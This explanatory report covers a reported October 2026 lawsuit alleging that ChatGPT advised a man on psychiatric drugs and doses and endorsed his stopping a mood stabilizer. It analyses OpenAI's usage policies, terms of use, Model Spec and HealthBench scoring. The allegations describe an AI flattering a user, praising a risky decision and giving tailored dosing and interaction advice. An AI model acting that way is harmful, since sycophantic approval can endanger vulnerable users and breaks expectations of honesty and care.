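# OpenAI's rules and safeguards on medical advice, and the Rosenthal lawsuit of October 2026

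## What David Rosenthal's complaint alleges

In October 2026, David Rosenthal, 39, sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in a civil court in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT advised him on which psychiatric drugs to take and in what doses, and that it supported his decision to stop taking a mood stabilizer his doctor had prescribed. He says this contributed to a mental health crisis that put him in hospital for weeks in 2025. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he accuses OpenAI of violating California law through ChatGPT's advice.

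A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit. It sets out the unproven allegations of the plaintiff, the person suing. No court had ruled on Rosenthal's allegations when Turktime published *ChatGPT'nin tavsiyeleri hastanelik etti* on 19 October.

The details of Rosenthal's account come from press reports, not from the complaint itself. The fullest reports are Al Bayan's *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates, and Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), in Turkish. Neither these two nor Turktime's report gives the exact filing date, the law firm, a full list of defendants, the legal grounds beyond the licensing claim, or the relief Rosenthal seeks. They do not identify the model that answered him or any drug he took, and they quote none of his chats. Al Bayan and Turktime both credit CBS News, so their agreement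 on a point is not independent confirmation of it.

### The alleged course of events

Al Bayan reports that Rosenthal, a man from Washington state, had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder before he began using ChatGPT. He had also had episodes of depression and symptoms associated with bipolar disorder, an illness of alternating mania and depression, according to the paper. It is unclear whether a doctor had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder.

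Rosenthal started using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry, according to Samanyolu Haber. His use then grew heavier, and he alleges that he became dependent on the chatbot. At some point he also began asking it which drugs to take, at what dose, and whether to follow his doctor's prescriptions. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, he did not need to sign up for a separate medical service to ask these questions.

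Rosenthal alleges that in those conversations ChatGPT gave him incorrect information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop the mood stabilizer. According to Al Bayan, he also blames the chatbot's repeated encouragement and constant praise for worsening his condition.

His mental health deteriorated, and he spent several weeks in psychiatric care during 2025. Al Bayan reports that he entered care voluntarily but that the stay ended with his involuntary commitment to a mental health facility. American states generally reserve involuntary commitment for people whose mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others, or leaves them unable to meet their basic needs. The press accounts do not give the legal ground for Rosenthal's commitment, but the change from voluntary to involuntary care suggests that his condition was serious and perhaps worsened after he was admitted.

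Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT kept giving him medical guidance after his discharge. That advice cannot have caused the earlier hospital stay, but it matters because he may have told ChatGPT about the stay. If he did, then on his account ChatGPT continued as before despite a clear warning. Whether he told it has not been reported.

If these dates are right, he entered hospital between June and December 2025, no more than seven months after he first used ChatGPT. A rule or product feature that OpenAI introduced in 2026 therefore could not have prevented the crisis, although it might be relevant to advice he received afterwards.

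### What mood stabilizers do, and the risk of stopping one

A mood stabilizer is a prescription drug that reduces swings between mania and depression. A person in a manic episode may sleep two or three hours a night without feeling tired, talk and plan very fast, spend money recklessly and, in severe cases, lose touch with reality. Lithium is the oldest mood stabilizer still widely used. Others, including valproate, carbamazepine and lamotrigine, also treat epilepsy. Doctors sometimes add lithium to an antidepressant when the antidepressant alone has not relieved depression, so the prescription alone does not show that Rosenthal's doctor had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder.

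Much of the value of these drugs is in prevention. Patients take them through long stretches of feeling well, when they can't see from day to day that the drug is working. The side effects are easy to notice. Patients commonly complain of tremor, weight gain and feeling mentally dull, and lithium can also harm the thyroid and kidneys. Many patients want to stop, and some have good reason to.

The danger depends largely on how people stop these drugs. Stopping lithium abruptly raises the risk of a new episode, particularly of mania, over the following months, and raises it more than a gradual reduction does. Doctors therefore usually lower the dose over weeks or months and watch for early signs of relapse, such as shorter sleep. Suddenly stopping an epilepsy drug can trigger seizures, chiefly in people who have epilepsy. Someone who has been off lamotrigine for more than a few days generally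 has to start again from a low dose, because starting too fast raises the risk of a severe skin reaction.

The risks of changing one drug depend partly on what else the patient takes. Over-the-counter ibuprofen can push lithium in the blood toward toxic levels. Valproate slows the body's clearance of lamotrigine, so a patient on both needs much less lamotrigine than usual. Antidepressants and the stimulants prescribed for attention deficit disorder can set off mania in some people with bipolar disorder. A mood stabilizer offers some protection against that, so stopping it can make the remaining drugs riskier. For someone with the history that Al Bayan describes, a safe answer to "can I stop this one?" would depend on every prescription, the diagnosis behind each, and how the person had been sleeping and behaving that week.

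Mania also makes cause and effect hard to separate. People entering a manic episode often feel unusually well, do not recognize that they are ill, and stop their medication as a result, so stopping can be an early symptom of a relapse as well as a cause. A defendant could argue that Rosenthal was already becoming ill when he raised the subject with ChatGPT. His lawyers could reply that an agreeable answer does the most harm to someone in that state. Comparing dated chat logs with pharmacy and hospital records would help establish the order of events.

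### Five allegations

The press accounts contain five separate allegations about ChatGPT and its design:

1. ChatGPT gave Rosenthal wrong information about drug interactions.
2. ChatGPT advised him on which drugs to take and on their dosage.
3. ChatGPT supported his decision to stop treatment that his doctor had prescribed.
4. Rosenthal became dependent on ChatGPT.
5. OpenAI designed ChatGPT to increase engagement, meaning how much people use it, at the expense of their safety.

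Al Bayan, Samanyolu Haber and Turktime all report the allegations about dosage and about support for departing from the prescription. Only Samanyolu Haber reports the allegations about dependence, engagement and wrong information on interactions, and only it specifies that the drug he stopped was a mood stabilizer.

The allegation about drug interactions is the simplest to test. A pharmacist with the chat logs and the names of the drugs could check each statement against standard references. A false statement about two drugs that Rosenthal never combined would show that ChatGPT was unreliable, but it would not explain why he fell ill.

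Rosenthal could object to advice on drugs and dosage even if ChatGPT named a dose that any psychiatrist would accept, on the grounds that an unlicensed system should not have chosen it for him. The distinction that matters is between tailored medical advice, which is fitted to one person's condition, and general health information of the kind found on a package leaflet. "The usual starting dose is 25 milligrams" is general information, while "Given your symptoms, go up to 50" is tailored advice. A long conversation can move from general information to tailored advice within a few messages, especially once the user has described a diagnosis and a list of prescriptions.

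The allegation about stopping treatment depends on ChatGPT's exact wording, which is not yet public. In all three accounts, Rosenthal made the decision himself and ChatGPT endorsed it; none mentions the chatbot proposing that he stop. But "supported" could cover a range of answers. ChatGPT might have acknowledged his frustration with side effects and urged him to call his doctor before changing anything, or it might have congratulated him on trusting his own judgment. The second answer would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or unsafe, and the constant praise that Al Bayan reports would fit that pattern. Sycophancy is especially hazardous when someone asks about stopping a drug, because the user has usually signaled which answer he hopes to hear.

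According to Al Bayan, Rosenthal also argues that ChatGPT should have declined to advise on medication and psychiatric conditions and referred him to his own doctor or a qualified specialist. This standard is demanding and goes further than a complaint about bad advice, because it would rule out some accurate and cautious answers along with the reckless ones.

Whether Rosenthal became dependent on ChatGPT is harder to establish than what it wrote to him. OpenAI's closest term is "emotional reliance", an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that displaces other people or duties, so heavy use alone would not qualify. The accounts do not give the hours Rosenthal spent or the number of messages he sent, and they do not describe what the chatbot displaced in his life. If it replaced his doctor, dependence would help explain why its approval mattered so much to him.

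According to Samanyolu Haber, the last allegation by Rosenthal's lawyers is that OpenAI built ChatGPT more to increase interaction than to keep users safe, and that this creates a particular risk for mental health. Chat logs alone could not prove this, because the allegation concerns the company's choices. The lawyers would need evidence from inside OpenAI, such as what its staff measured, what they knew about flattering answers and what trade-offs they made. They would then have to connect those decisions to the answers Rosenthal received.

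How much each allegation matters in court depends on the causes of action. Another suit in San Francisco Superior Court shows some of the possible grounds. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) names three OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Its grounds include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, a California statute on unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The allegation about engagement would be central to a claim of defective design. A claim of unlicensed practice would depend mainly on the advice itself and less on why OpenAI designed ChatGPT as it did. The press accounts do not make clear which of these grounds Rosenthal has pleaded alongside the licensing claim.

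### Rules for users, instructions to models and safeguards

OpenAI has tried to govern medical conversations in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each can look like a "policy against medical advice".

The usage policies are OpenAI's published rules on what people may use its products for. They are addressed to users and to businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI can restrict or close the account of anyone who breaks them. The policies do not themselves change what ChatGPT writes. If a user who has never read them asks for a dosage, the answer depends on how the model was trained.

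The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. For health questions, it covers what a good reply contains, when the model should express doubt, and when it should refer the user to a professional. Engineers can use such a document to guide training and judge the results, but a model can still depart from it, especially in long conversations unlike those OpenAI tested.

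A safeguard is training, a filter, a warning or a product feature meant to prevent harmful answers or limit their effects. Examples include a program that detects signs of a crisis and displays a helpline number, and a reminder to take a break after hours of chatting. Turktime notes that OpenAI had said before the suit that it was still improving safeguards that direct users in sensitive situations to real-world support. Such measures can be tested by checking whether filters catch dangerous exchanges and whether warnings change what users do.

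Suppose a user tells ChatGPT, "I feel fine now, so I'm going to stop my mood stabilizer tonight." The usage policies bear on whether he may seek this kind of advice from ChatGPT. The Model Spec describes the reply OpenAI would want, perhaps one that explains the risk of stopping suddenly and urges him to call the prescriber first. The safeguards affect what he sees. If ChatGPT replies "Good for you", the user may have broken a rule, the model may have departed from its instructions, and a filter may have failed to catch the exchange. Each failure involves a different party or decision, so each affects who is to blame differently.

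OpenAI revises each of these rules and safeguards at different times. Even if it had a published rule in late 2025, a matching safeguard may not have been running when Rosenthal asked about his medication. A safeguard could also have been running before any published rule mentioned it.

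## The usage policy on tailored medical advice

OpenAI has worded its rule on medical advice in three ways since January 2025. Each version restricts tailored advice unless a professional is involved, but the versions differ in whom they cover. The latest version does not cover a patient who asks ChatGPT about his own prescription, and arguably the earlier two don't either.

### The wording and its dates

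The usage policy in force when Rosenthal started using ChatGPT dates from 29 January 2025. According to the Canadian broadcaster CTV News, it barred users from activities that could significantly affect the "safety, wellbeing, or rights of others", including "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice". A developer quotes more of the clause in *API usage policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In that quotation, the ban covers advice given "without review by a qualified professional" and without disclosing that AI was used.

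OpenAI published the next version no later than 3 October 2025. A printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) from that day gives 29 October as the effective date, so customers had at least 26 days' notice. The new text bars "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless there is "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A second printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), from 7 November, shows the rule in force in the same words.

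That wording stood for more than a year. In July 2026 *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, logged an edit to the page but listed only a new language selector and header. OpenAI published a substantial revision on 21 October 2026, which took effect on 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported changes on access to the models through intermediaries, the training of rival models, minors, high-stakes uses and national security. It did not mention professional advice, and neither does OpenAI's own changelog, unless the company meant the phrase "requirements for high-stakes uses" to cover it.

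The advice rule had nevertheless changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a license unless, as before, a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It no longer gives legal and medical advice as examples. A new sentence forbids customers to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials".

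| In force from | What the rule covers | Professional's part |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" | Review by a qualified professional, plus disclosure of the use of AI |
| 29 October 2025 | "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" | "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" |
| 20 November 2026 | "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" | Same as in October 2025 |

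OpenAI published the latest version of its usage policy two days after Turktime reported Rosenthal's suit. No public evidence connects the two events, and OpenAI probably began preparing a revision this broad well before the suit became news.

### Whom the rule binds

The list of prohibited uses begins with "you cannot use our services for", so the rule is a condition OpenAI sets for its customers and does not bind the model or the company itself. If ChatGPT encourages a man to stop taking a drug, and no outside developer is involved, only the man could have broken the usage policy.

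Whether a patient who asks ChatGPT for medical advice has broken the October 2025 version depends on the word "provision". A therapist who pastes a client's history into ChatGPT and passes on the answer is providing advice with OpenAI's service, and so is a start-up that sells a medication coach. A patient who types in a question is asking for advice, not providing it in the ordinary sense of the word. The opposing argument is that he still uses the service for the provision of advice to himself. CTV News read the rule roughly that way, as a limit on what users may do with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not address the point in its statement to the broadcaster.

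The January 2025 wording fits a lone patient even less well, because it concerned harm to "others" and someone asking about his own pills mainly puts himself at risk. The clause also seems to have been part of the rules for developers. The forum user quotes it while asking about the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI's changelog describes the January 2024 policies as giving "more service-specific guidance" and the October 2025 policies as a "universal set" across its products, which suggests that different products had different rules in between. The legal writer Kit Yona, in *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice*, quotes earlier language that gave people flexibility in how they used the services. If ordinary ChatGPT users were covered only by general rules like these, OpenAI had no specific ban on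 seeking tailored medical advice for most of the time that matters in Rosenthal's case.

The 2026 wording largely removes the doubt. A patient who consults ChatGPT about himself is not building a tool or offering one to others, but someone who publishes such a tool is clearly covered. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes OpenAI's service terms, which require anyone who makes a GPT, a customized version of ChatGPT, to ensure that it complies with the usage policies. A hobbyist who shares a "psychiatric medication adviser" GPT would need to involve a licensed professional.

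OpenAI forbids its customers to offer a tool that gives tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement, but its own chatbot did so if Rosenthal's account is accurate. This did not breach the usage policies, since they do not govern OpenAI's conduct. But the rule suggests that OpenAI regarded such advice as risky enough to restrict when other companies gave it.

### What "appropriate involvement" asks of a patient

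The usage policies do not define "appropriate involvement". The phrase could mean that a doctor reads each answer before the patient sees it, checks a sample every week, or once helped write the app's instructions. The older standard was more concrete because it required a professional to review the advice.

Even the older standard confused people who wanted to follow it. The developer on OpenAI's forum had built an app in which a model acted as an "expert longevity doctor". The app was becoming popular, and the developer wanted to earn money from it and asked in the thread's title whether a professional had to review the chat messages. The app stored no persistent or personal data, so a doctor would have had to read the conversations as they happened, which few small developers could afford.

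If the October 2025 rule applies to a patient using ChatGPT alone at home, its condition that a licensed professional be involved is close to unworkable. ChatGPT answers within seconds, and no clinician has seen the reply. It would be sensible for him to take the reply to a pharmacist before acting on it, and that might count as involvement, but the chatbot would already have given the advice. He could also argue that a licensed professional is involved because his doctor wrote the prescription. That argument would excuse almost every patient, and it is weakest when he is asking whether to depart from the prescription. The only sure way to comply would be not to ask, and he wouldn't know that unless he read a policy page that most users never open.

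Another rule in the 2025 policies bars "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists medicine among those areas. It adds little here, because a man who decides to stop his medication after a chat has made the decision himself. A human has therefore reviewed it, even if he was in no condition to review it well. The 2026 version extends the rule to actions and other steps that materially affect a person's safety, which would matter for software that cancels a prescription by itself but probably not for a conversation.

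### Two questions about a mood stabilizer

Suppose a patient asks ChatGPT how mood stabilizers work and why doctors usually lower the dose slowly. None of the three versions restricts general health information like this. He then writes that he has taken valproate for two years and felt well since the spring, and asks whether he can stop.

The second question invites tailored advice. *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025), by the law firm KJK, treats diagnosing and recommending drugs or doses as tailored. *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, by CLEAR, an association of licensing bodies, similarly lists diagnosing a condition and prescribing treatment. If ChatGPT tells him he can stop, or gives him a schedule for cutting the dose, it is doing what his psychiatrist needs a license to do.

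Who has then broken the policy depends on the date and the product:

- Before 29 October 2025, probably no one, if the clause applied only to developers.
- From 29 October 2025 to 19 November 2026, perhaps the patient, if asking for advice counts as its "provision".
- Since 20 November 2026, no one, because he has not offered a tool to anybody else.

If he asks the same question in a start-up's app built on OpenAI's model, and the app answers in the same way, the start-up breaches all three versions of the policy unless a professional was sufficiently involved.

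Whether advice is general or tailored also depends on the answer as well as the question. ChatGPT could answer his request with general facts about relapse and a suggestion to call the prescriber. But "don't stop until you have spoken to your doctor" is advice to a particular person about a particular drug. It is also the safest sentence in the reply, and a rule that forbade it would be absurd. Conversely, a user can disguise a personal question as a general one. He might ask how quickly doctors usually taper valproate in an adult who has been stable for two years, and receive in general terms everything he needs to taper the drug without a doctor. The usage policies contain no test for either case.

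### The rumor of November 2025

The October 2025 wording attracted little public attention until it took effect. In early November, posts spread on social media claiming that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice. PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* cites the search consultant David McSweeney, who traced the story to a single report by the news outlet Nexta, where someone had mistaken the new policy language for a change in the product. The betting platform Kalshi repeated the claim as breaking news in a post it later deleted, according to techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor*.

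Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health AI, replied on X that the claim was "not true" and that the terms' language on legal and medical advice was not new. He wrote that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would remain a "great resource" for understanding legal and health information. OpenAI gave CTV News nearly the same statement. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported on 17 November that the company also said it had not changed how the model behaves.

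Journalists found nothing to contradict OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's behavior had not changed. Bloomberg Government noted that ChatGPT still produced legal advice on request, including draft contracts. The law firm Baker Donelson likewise told clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask the tools for medical advice. Neither compared answers to the same medical questions from before and after 29 October, so the evidence that behavior stayed the same is mostly OpenAI's word. The claim is credible, since editing a web page does not retrain a model.

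The confusion continued anyway. Bloomberg Government reported that some lawyers celebrated what they thought was an outright ban on legal advice. In December, KJK still used a headline in which OpenAI "bans" personalized professional advice.

If OpenAI's denial is correct and ChatGPT behaved the same way before and after 29 October, the new policy did not make ChatGPT more careful about medication. OpenAI could not then cite the October revision in the Rosenthal case as an improvement that protected users in the last months of 2025.

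### An old limit or a liability shield

Considerable evidence supports OpenAI's view that it merely restated an existing limit. The January 2025 policy already named tailored medical advice, and the clause was probably older, since OpenAI described the January update in its changelog only as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws". In a February 2023 entry, OpenAI had already mentioned specific guidance for industries it considered high risk.

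However, the denial omits some real changes. The October 2025 text moved the limit into a single list for all products, replaced "review" with the looser "involvement", and dropped the requirement to disclose the use of AI. The new rule was in some respects easier for developers to satisfy, and it may have been the first version that applied to ordinary ChatGPT users.

Several lawyers saw the policy revisions as a way to protect OpenAI from lawsuits. Brenda Leong, director of the AI division at the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Baker Donelson described the revisions as an attempt to limit liability by notifying users that answers do not replace professional advice. Oliver Roberts of the firm Holtzman Vogel agreed that the wording shifted liability but doubted that anyone knew whether it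 would be enough. He also said OpenAI might be able to countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, on the ground that the user had violated its terms.

The two readings are compatible, because an old limit can also be a useful defense. OpenAI's treatment of its product is better evidence of its purpose than the rule's wording. A company that wanted to keep patients from seeking tailored advice would warn them in the chat or train the model to hold back. By its own account, OpenAI revised the rule in October 2025 and left the product alone, which a company could do if it mainly wanted protection. This doesn't prove a defensive motive, since OpenAI may have thought the model's existing training was good enough.

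The 2026 revision gives OpenAI less protection in cases involving individual patients. The rule is now aimed at people who build or offer tools, so OpenAI can hardly accuse someone of breaking it by asking about his own lithium. To accuse a patient of breaking its rules, OpenAI has to rely on a different document.

### The terms of use on relying on answers

The terms of use are the contract between OpenAI and the individual user. Press coverage in November 2025 sometimes confused them with the usage policies, which the contract requires users to follow. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, users agree not to rely on answers as their only source of factual information or "as a substitute for professional advice". Before using an answer, they must check that it is accurate and suits their purpose. In a passage in capitals, they also accept that they use answers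 at their "sole risk". The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's last 12 months of payments, whichever is greater, as far as the law permits.

These provisions fit a patient at home much better than the usage policies do. They do not forbid him to ask about his prescription, but they make him responsible for what he does with the answer, which is the transfer of responsibility that Leong described. The duty to evaluate the answer is the weak point, because a patient often asks when he cannot judge the matter himself, and he is even less able to judge it when he is entering a manic episode.

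A harder provision to interpret says users must not use output "relating to a person" for a purpose that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as making a medical decision "about them". Most of the other examples are decisions that one party makes about another, on credit, housing or employment, so the provision seems aimed at insurers, employers and clinics. Read literally, it would also stop a patient from letting an answer about himself influence his own treatment, which would be hard to reconcile with Singhal's description of ChatGPT as a great resource on health.

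### Which version applied to Rosenthal

Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT in June 2025, under the January 2025 policy. That policy remained in force through 28 October, although its replacement was online by the beginning of the month. Anything ChatGPT told him about his mood stabilizer in the summer or early autumn therefore falls under the older wording, which refers to harm to "others" and appears to focus on developers.

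The October 2025 wording covers conversations from 29 October onward. The press accounts do not give a date for his decision to stop the drug. But he made it before a stay of several weeks in 2025, and the January policy was in force for about five of the seven months from June to December, so its wording is more likely to apply. If he asked in November, OpenAI could cite a clearer rule, though it would still have to argue that a patient who seeks advice is engaged in the "provision" of it.

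It is less clear which rules cover the advice he says he received after leaving hospital. The October 2025 policy applies if he was discharged after it took effect, and the new terms of use also cover any advice from 2026. The previous terms cover his 2025 conversations. The November 2026 usage policy took effect after he sued, so it does not apply to any of the conversations behind his complaint.

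## How OpenAI tells its models to answer health questions

OpenAI's Model Spec covers how ChatGPT should respond when someone asks about their medication, which the usage policies do not address. Throughout 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to inform people about medical matters but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. If Rosenthal's account is accurate, ChatGPT did not follow this guidance.

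### What force the Model Spec has

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI's March post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains and tests models against the document, which it writes mainly for human readers.

Users can lose their accounts for breaking OpenAI's usage policies, but there is no penalty when a model departs from the Spec. If training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the model or the Spec. OpenAI does not claim that its models already behave as the Spec describes, and it usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what they currently do.

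The March post gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behavior. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may apply its training differently in unfamiliar ones. Months of conversation about several psychiatric drugs with a user who is becoming ill could easily fall outside what OpenAI trained for.

Rosenthal's lawyers could still use the Spec in court to show what OpenAI considered a good answer. OpenAI could reply that it had published a goal and promised nothing, but that reply would be weaker for the passages it calls public commitments. In one of these, which is relevant to the allegation about engagement, OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site.

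### The rule on regulated advice

The Model Spec of February 2025 already contained the rule "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which the blogger Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI published the version of 11 April before Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT in June. That version says the model should "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" that is best given by a licensed professional (OpenAI, 2025). The model should also add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help where appropriate, or both.

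OpenAI gives the rule "developer" authority, which means a company that builds an app on the model can change the rule, but a user can't. If a patient types "skip the warnings and just tell me whether to stop", ChatGPT still shouldn't give a definitive answer.

OpenAI uses two sample exchanges to show which replies it allows. In the medical one, a user says he gets dizzy and cannot see when he stands up too quickly, and asks what is wrong with him. The approved reply explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It lists common causes, including dehydration and certain medications, and suggests standing up slowly. It also recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The reply marked as a violation is just "You have orthostatic hypotension." That may well be right, but it presents a likely explanation as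 a diagnosis.

In the other exchange, a user asks whether to buy a company's stock. In the reply marked as a violation, the model politely refuses, saying that it is not a licensed adviser and that the choice depends on the user's goals. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but it adds that most people do better with broad index funds and offers to set out the arguments on each side. OpenAI therefore counts an unhelpful refusal as a failure too. Rosenthal reportedly holds that ChatGPT should have declined to advise on medication and sent him to a doctor. That is stricter than the Spec, which calls for the referral but also for useful information about the drug.

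Neither example involves a prescription. By analogy, if a man asks whether he can stop valproate after two good years, the model should explain why doctors continue it in patients who feel well and what can happen if he stops suddenly, and tell him to call his prescriber first. Answering "Yes, you sound ready" would be like giving the one-line diagnosis. The rule is harder to apply when someone has already decided and wants approval, because praising a decision is not, strictly speaking, advising it, though the difference would mean little to the patient.

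In the Spec's next passage, on mental health, OpenAI says it wants the model to avoid "recommending specific treatments or medication", giving diagnoses or "normalizing harmful behavior". If ChatGPT told Rosenthal which psychiatric drugs to take, it departed from this passage as well as from the rule on regulated advice. The passage also encourages the model to acknowledge the user's feelings and reinforce "positive behavior". If a man writes that he is finally taking charge of his life by quitting his pills, a model trained to be supportive may accept his view that the decision is positive. The passage also has lower authority, so a user can override it with an explicit instruction.

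The April version has a stricter rule that neither users nor developers can override. The rule requires the model to avoid advice that "if improper could result in immediate physical harm". Advice to take a dangerously high dose of lithium would probably be covered, but advice to stop taking a mood stabilizer often would not, because a relapse can take weeks or months to develop.

On 27 October 2025, two days before the new usage policy took effect, OpenAI (2025) published a version of its instructions to the models that repeats the rule on regulated advice and the dizziness example word for word. It adds a passage on recognizing signs of delusion and mania. A week later, Karan Singhal wrote that "Model behavior remains unchanged," in a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The wording supports his claim to the extent that OpenAI had not changed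 its published instructions on medical advice. The exact date of Rosenthal's conversations therefore matters less here than under the usage policies.

The overview of the February 2025 Spec lists three aims, one of which is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). A disclaimer can serve that aim even when the patient ignores it.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values. It wants its models to stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's capacity to make their own choices, and act with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because smarter models, taking more consequential actions, need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The press coverage does not connect the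 revision with Rosenthal's suit.

It is unclear whether the rule on regulated advice has changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted some defaults and retired most of its detailed style guidance, but does not mention medical advice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". That makes a reversal on medical advice unlikely, but OpenAI could have reworded a rule of a few lines without affecting his overall judgment.

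Several of the general provisions would apply to a question about medication in any case. Newsroom America reports that "care" includes following relevant professional norms. The model should also not adopt a point of view just because it thinks the user wants to hear it, which is relevant when someone wants approval to stop taking a drug.

The provisions on human agency are harder to apply to him. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise "overlooked consequences" and help the user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. If a man says he is stopping lithium, the model would warn him about relapse, encourage him to call his doctor and leave the choice to him. This is reasonable for most adults, but it offers less protection to someone entering a manic episode, who may dismiss the warning.

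OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec on using memories and earlier conversations. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should weigh the benefit of using this information against the risk that it is outdated or misread, and should state its assumption or ask if something is unclear or sensitive. Suppose a user mentions lithium in March and asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee in May. To answer usefully, the model needs to connect the two and check whether he still takes lithium. But an answer based on his prescriptions is closer to tailored medical advice.

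### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI measures the quality of health answers with a separate test, HealthBench, which it released in May 2025. The test works in four steps:

1. OpenAI collected 5,000 conversations about health. It generated some with language models and took others from sessions in which people tried to provoke bad answers. The users include patients and health workers, and each conversation ends with a message that the model being tested must answer.
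2. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for a good or bad reply and gave each one a weight between −10 and 10 points. In all, 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries took part. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* puts the total at 48,000 criteria.
3. Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. OpenAI compared these decisions with those of doctors and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as doctors agree with each other, The Decoder reports.
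4. The points for all the criteria met, including negative ones, are added up and divided by the highest total a reply could earn. The model's overall score is its average across the conversations, and a negative average counts as zero.

In this hypothetical example, a user writes that he has felt well for a year and will stop his lithium tonight. The table shows how three possible replies score on six invented criteria. Each score is a fraction of 25, the total points for the positive criteria.

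| Criterion | Points | Short warning | Long reply with a schedule | "Good for you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that stopping suddenly can bring on a relapse | +10 | Met | Met | – |
| Urges him to call the prescriber first | +7 | Met | Met | – |
| Asks what else he takes and how he has been sleeping | +5 | – | Met | – |
| Lists early signs of relapse | +3 | – | Met | – |
| Gives him a schedule for cutting the dose himself | −8 | – | Met | – |
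| Praises the decision to stop | −10 | – | – | Met |
| **Score** | | 17/25 = 68% | 17/25 = 68% | −10/25 = −40% |

The short warning and the long reply get the same score, although a psychiatrist might object strongly to the schedule. If a model gave these three replies in three similar conversations, its average score would be 32%. Someone who saw only that average would not know that one of the three replies had congratulated a patient on stopping his medication.

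### The scores since 2025

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in June 2025, scored 32.0% on HealthBench. o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 59.8%, according to a chart OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models. On HealthBench Hard, a set of more difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and o3 scored 31.6%. The press accounts don't identify the model that answered Rosenthal, so neither model's scores can be tied to his conversations.

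The same chart includes HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. All seven models, including GPT-4o, scored above 82% on it. This suggests that GPT-4o usually did what physicians agreed was important and lost most of its points on other criteria.

OpenAI also compared its models with doctors. The Decoder reports that doctors improved answers from September 2024 models when they could edit them, and that doctors writing without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors. The scoring method may explain part of that lead, because a doctor who writes three good sentences will miss criteria that a full page would meet.

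OpenAI has since built a successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work: care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians settled the criteria for each example. The researchers deliberately chose examples that were difficult for OpenAI's current models.

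GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% on this test and physicians scored 43.7%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for health professionals, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0%. The Decoder asks how much of that 11-point gain comes from the clinical product and how much from how OpenAI built the test. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 46.2%, so the general models had barely improved.

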